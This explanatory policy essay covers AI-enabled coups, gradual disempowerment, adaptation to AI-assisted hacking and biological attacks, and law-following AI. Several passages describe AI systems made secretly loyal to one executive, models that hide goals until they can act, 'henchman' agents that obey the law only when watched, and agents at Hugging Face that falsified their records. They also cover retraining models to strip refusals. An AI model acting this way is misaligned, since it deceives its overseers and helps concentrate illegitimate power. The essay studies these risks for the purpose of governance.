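With $r$ at 1%, a plot that needs ten people has a 90% chance of avoiding exposure, while one that needs 500 has less than a 1% chance. If the plotter replaces the 500 soldiers with robots that all run the same AI model, their decisions are no longer independent, and he in effect has to win over only one soldier. (Human soldiers also influence one another, so the calculation exaggerates how safe a human army is.)

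*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what could happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Forethought thinks AI could remove this protection.

One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because war seems close. The robots must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which comes first. If the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

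A chief executive whose company has replaced its researchers with AI could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including the ones the company sells to the army. Auditors might miss this if the company's AI was much better than theirs. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought says such deception was still basic and easy to detect in 2025.

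Even without robots in the army, a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could escape the usual checks on power. They could design weapons in secret and have automated factories build them, with no employees to leak the plan. A president might not need weapons, because AI advisers could find loopholes in the constitution, write propaganda for particular groups of voters and pick out opponents to prosecute.

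Restriction could make all this easier by giving fewer people access. Forethought is especially worried about a single national project, because no rival developer could check its systems and the army would depend on one supplier. A weaker version of the problem already exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations so they could repair their software first. There was a good security reason for this, but it also meant one company chose who got the best hacking tool.

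Governments could abuse such choices too. The federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 can last up to 30 days before a model's release. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the order came soon after a public clash over the military's use of Claude. It says this raised understandable concerns that officials could use model reviews and export controls for purposes other than safety.

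### Spreading control without arming everyone

Forethought recommends dividing control over powerful AI among people who can stop one another. No individual should command enough military robots to stage a coup, so orders could pass through several officers or need several approvals. The army should buy from more than one supplier, and the suppliers should not all rely on the same AI. Each weapon should also have an off switch that does not depend on the AI.

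Inside AI companies, different teams would control different stages of training, and auditors would see the training data and code as well as the finished model. Each company would record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, so that anyone could later check whether someone had altered them.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because the leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. Also, many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if power were already within reach.

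The best reply to the coup argument is that an unregulated company can have exclusive access too. A chief executive whose AI researchers answer only to him could carry out a secret plan more easily without inspections. Forethought also wants governments to require safeguards by law, and suggests that companies might need approval for certain dangerous projects. Its argument therefore counts against concentrating control more than against restriction. An inspectorate that answers to the legislature and the courts as well as the president could make a coup less likely.

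Forethought thinks some AI capabilities are too dangerous to share widely, so it doesn't rely on wide sharing alone to prevent this kind of takeover. It would give most people access to AI that is good at strategy, but restrict advanced weapons design to several government bodies and give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems. Limiting a dangerous capability to a few dozen holders who watch one another avoids both the risk that a single holder seizes power and the likely catastrophe if thousands hold it.

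### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A government could become unaccountable without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and interpret the law as judges and officials. If AI did most of this work, a state could keep or increase its effective control while having much less reason to listen to voters.

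They compare this with states that live mainly on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its people has less reason to give them a say, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It would also have better tools for watching the public and breaking up protests, and its police would never refuse an order out of sympathy with the crowd. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised politicians on what to decide.

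Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make this worse. People would be able to buy food, but they would depend on the government for it. Kulveit and colleagues say the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, whereas until now citizens have had economic leverage over the state.

Norway weakens the comparison with oil states. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. Established democracies might likewise survive AI if they wrote protections into law while citizens still had economic power.

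In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would resist. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but ignore forces that could reverse them, such as social movements and political conflict. He expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This seems right about the early stages, since voters and unions still have a great deal of power.

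But resistance could come too late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of automation, then collapse before it is complete. Workers would have little reason to protest while their pay was rising, and little power to do so effectively once it had collapsed.

None of this has happened yet. Labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and unemployment was still below 5% in 2026. The danger comes from governments and companies adopting AI, so this isn't really an argument against restricting it. Leaving developers alone wouldn't prevent the danger, and neither would a limit on training runs if existing models could already do most jobs. Keeping people in the courts, the police and the senior civil service would be more relevant, though a state that did so might fear falling behind one that didn't. Kulveit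 and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the danger.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into stages: the development of an AI capability, its spread, its dangerous use, the first harm and the wider effects. Licensing and containment act on the first two stages, while adaptation is meant to reduce the harm that follows from a given level of development and spread.

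Suppose a gang uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff addresses private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails, which is defence. It can also plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful, which is a remedy. If there are $n$ attempts, each succeeds with probability $p$ and a success does damage $D$, the expected harm is

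$$n \times p \times D$$

Halving all three therefore cuts the harm by seven-eighths, although no single measure is very effective. This approach works less well if one success could kill millions, because a remedy can't bring them back and even a small $p$ may be too high.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important as training gets cheaper and more developers can reach a given capability. Adaptation also lets scientists keep using a model's knowledge of viruses, which a developer might otherwise remove for fear that terrorists would use it. But Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to restrictions on AI, not a replacement.

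Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are more sceptical of restriction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their 2026 follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not expect, and that this could justify banning the sale of some models.

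Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject such measures outright, but want a stronger justification for them. Their main objection is that preventing the spread of AI would require increasingly harsh rules, starting with limits on open-weight models and perhaps ending with limits on where researchers may travel. Even then, one discovery that made training cheap could defeat the rules, and a country that had relied on those rules would have few other defences.

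Opponents of restriction point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations removed most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking. This is a good reason to doubt officials' ability to predict what a technology will be used for. But an AI agent may be able to break into a bank by itself, which encryption can't do.

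Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That claim is too strong for training, since frontier developers still need tens of thousands of scarce chips, but it is much closer to the truth for models that anyone can already download. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. Restriction may look attractive partly because a president can order it alone.

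### Finding and fixing software flaws

Computer security has recovered from similar shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have been better than any human at finding some kinds of flaw for years, and anyone can download them. They have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own code than attackers do.

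But a fuzzer only finds the flaw, and someone still has to turn it into an attack. Anthropic says engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. AI can also carry out much of a break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and the hackers had to check the agent's results because it sometimes made them up.

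Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, within 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. Each attempt cost about £65. The agency also found that the models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The break-ins of the following summer suggest that this helps only defenders who are watching for intrusions. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents using AI-assisted monitoring, but the Australian agency that runs Medicare did not notice the break-in to its systems.

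Defenders also have to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws across all the major operating systems and browsers. Steffenson warns in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals went online for efficiency and put off dealing with the security risks. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

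Suppose that half of the machines with a given flaw get repaired every $h$ months, and that attackers obtain a tool able to exploit it $L$ months after defenders do. The share of machines still open to attack at that point is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

The table uses invented repair speeds and AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

| Time to repair half the machines | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
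|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% |

Browsers may do better than the first row, while old hospital equipment may be closer to the last row, where three extra months of warning make little difference. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the users slowest to install it may be in more danger after its release.

The United States has begun to coordinate this work. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the June executive order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to organise scanning for flaws and decide which to fix first. Narayanan and Kapoor had only heard rumours of the order when they complained that federal action on resilience was lacking. However, setting priorities does not ensure that repairs are installed in places such as small-town water plants.

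Small Wars Journal also claims that Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 have "Mythos-like capabilities", which would mean defenders have already lost their head start. The official tests of the newer Kimi K3 make the claim doubtful, since even K3 was well behind the leading closed models at attacking browsers.

AI probably favours attackers while old software flaws remain unrepaired, but it could favour defenders later, because a program has a limited number of flaws and its owner can search for them before release. However, people with little training now use AI to write software, which adds new flaws. Resilience could replace restriction if most important systems were repaired within weeks and the rest could fail without killing anyone. Until then, resilience depends partly on restriction, because defenders get a head start only if the best hacking models are not widely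 available for a while.

### Why biology is harder

A biological attack requires much more than information. Narayanan and Kapoor say an attacker must also get materials, use specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skills. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a group has a 50% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises its chance on two of the steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 10%. If better controls on materials then cut its chance on one of the other steps from 50% to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 2%, lower than before the group had AI.

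This is a strong argument for acting on the physical steps, which would also stop attackers who never use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and governments to track access to dangerous materials. But these measures are also restrictions. A DNA company would have to refuse orders before any harm occurred, even though it isn't responsible for what a terrorist does. In biology, resilience largely moves the precursor rule from the AI developer to the laboratory supplier.

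Suppliers may well be a better place for controls than AI developers, because a supplier can inspect an order more easily than a developer can judge a question about viruses. The controls would have to cover nearly every supplier, though, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. They would also become less effective if AI could coach a beginner through laboratory work or redesign a pathogen to avoid screening.

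Responding to a biological attack takes much longer than responding to a software attack. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine tested in large trials almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. If infections kept doubling every five days, 100 cases would become 6,400 in a month.

The evidence on biology is also weaker than the evidence on hacking, because researchers can let an AI attack a simulated company network but can't safely test whether a beginner with AI could start an epidemic. Widely available AI would be tolerable without limits on the models if physical controls stopped nearly all attempts and countries could contain an outbreak before a vaccine was ready. COVID-19 gives little reason to think countries can contain an outbreak without a vaccine. The case for keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities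 out of circulation is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking.

### Building AI that obeys the law

Developers could also make AI systems refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it suits the person they work for. A henchman might still obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents, especially those in government, to obey the law even when nobody is watching, as people often do.

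The law places duties on people and on organisations that act through people, but not on AI agents. Holding companies liable fills some of this gap, but governments often have legal immunity. Cases can also fail because nobody intended the act, which is probably the obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI over the Medicare breach.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. The duties would set a standard for the agents' designers. After something like the Medicare breach, a court could ask whether OpenAI had built an agent that respects the law on unauthorised access, instead of looking for a person who meant to break in. Anyone wanting to use an agent in a high-stakes role, particularly in government, would first have to show that it obeys the law. This is also a form of licensing, but for particular uses rather than for training.

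Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and apply them with some reliability, which makes the idea more practical. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) have developed it into a wider research programme. They want AI systems to follow the content of laws, to use judges' methods when a rule is unclear, and to copy legal arrangements that already govern trust between people. For instance, an employee who doubts whether an instruction covers something may have a duty to ask, and an AI agent could have the same duty.

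They suggest that an agent could follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, even if those rules don't legally apply to it. California's law on frontier AI already describes some risks this way. This approach doesn't fully solve the problem of intent, because many crimes depend on what the person knew. An agent's written reasoning might help show what it knew, as it did for some agents at Hugging Face, though others there falsified their records.

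Someone also has to choose whose law applies. An AI agent built in California might run on a server in Singapore for a customer in Iran. If it follows local law everywhere, it could help a dictatorship prosecute critics. If it always follows its developer's law, other countries lose some control over what happens in their territory. For reasons like this, Kolt and colleagues treat legality as a minimum standard and leave many of the choices open.

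Law-following AI could do most to prevent coups. If every military robot runs a model that refuses illegal orders, all of them refuse together, so the model's reliability is extremely important. If it refuses 99% of the time and a general tries 100 independently worded orders, there is a 63% chance that it obeys at least one. Using models from several developers would help. But Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup aren't illegal, and that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is.

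### What happens when users retrain the model

All of this assumes that nobody retrains the model to stop refusing, as users of open-weight models often can. Retraining is getting easier to delegate to AI agents. Import AI (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, which measures how much an agent can improve an open-weight model by training it further. The top score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. The benchmark doesn't test the removal of safeguards, but the results suggest that people who can't retrain a model themselves may soon be able to ask an agent to do it. A law-following agent might refuse, but an agent that someone had already modified to stop refusing would not.

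Some protections are harder to undo. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse questions. A hidden fingerprint could help investigators trace where a modified copy came from, although neither measure makes the copy comply with the law.

Law-following AI could therefore be enough where the operator controls the weights, answers to a court and lets outsiders test the system. Government departments and large companies, which would run many of the agents with real power over people's lives, can meet those conditions, but a criminal with a downloaded model does not. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures that would keep AI henchmen off large computing clusters, but the owners of those clusters would then have to check what their customers were running. Smaller models on private machines would escape these checks.
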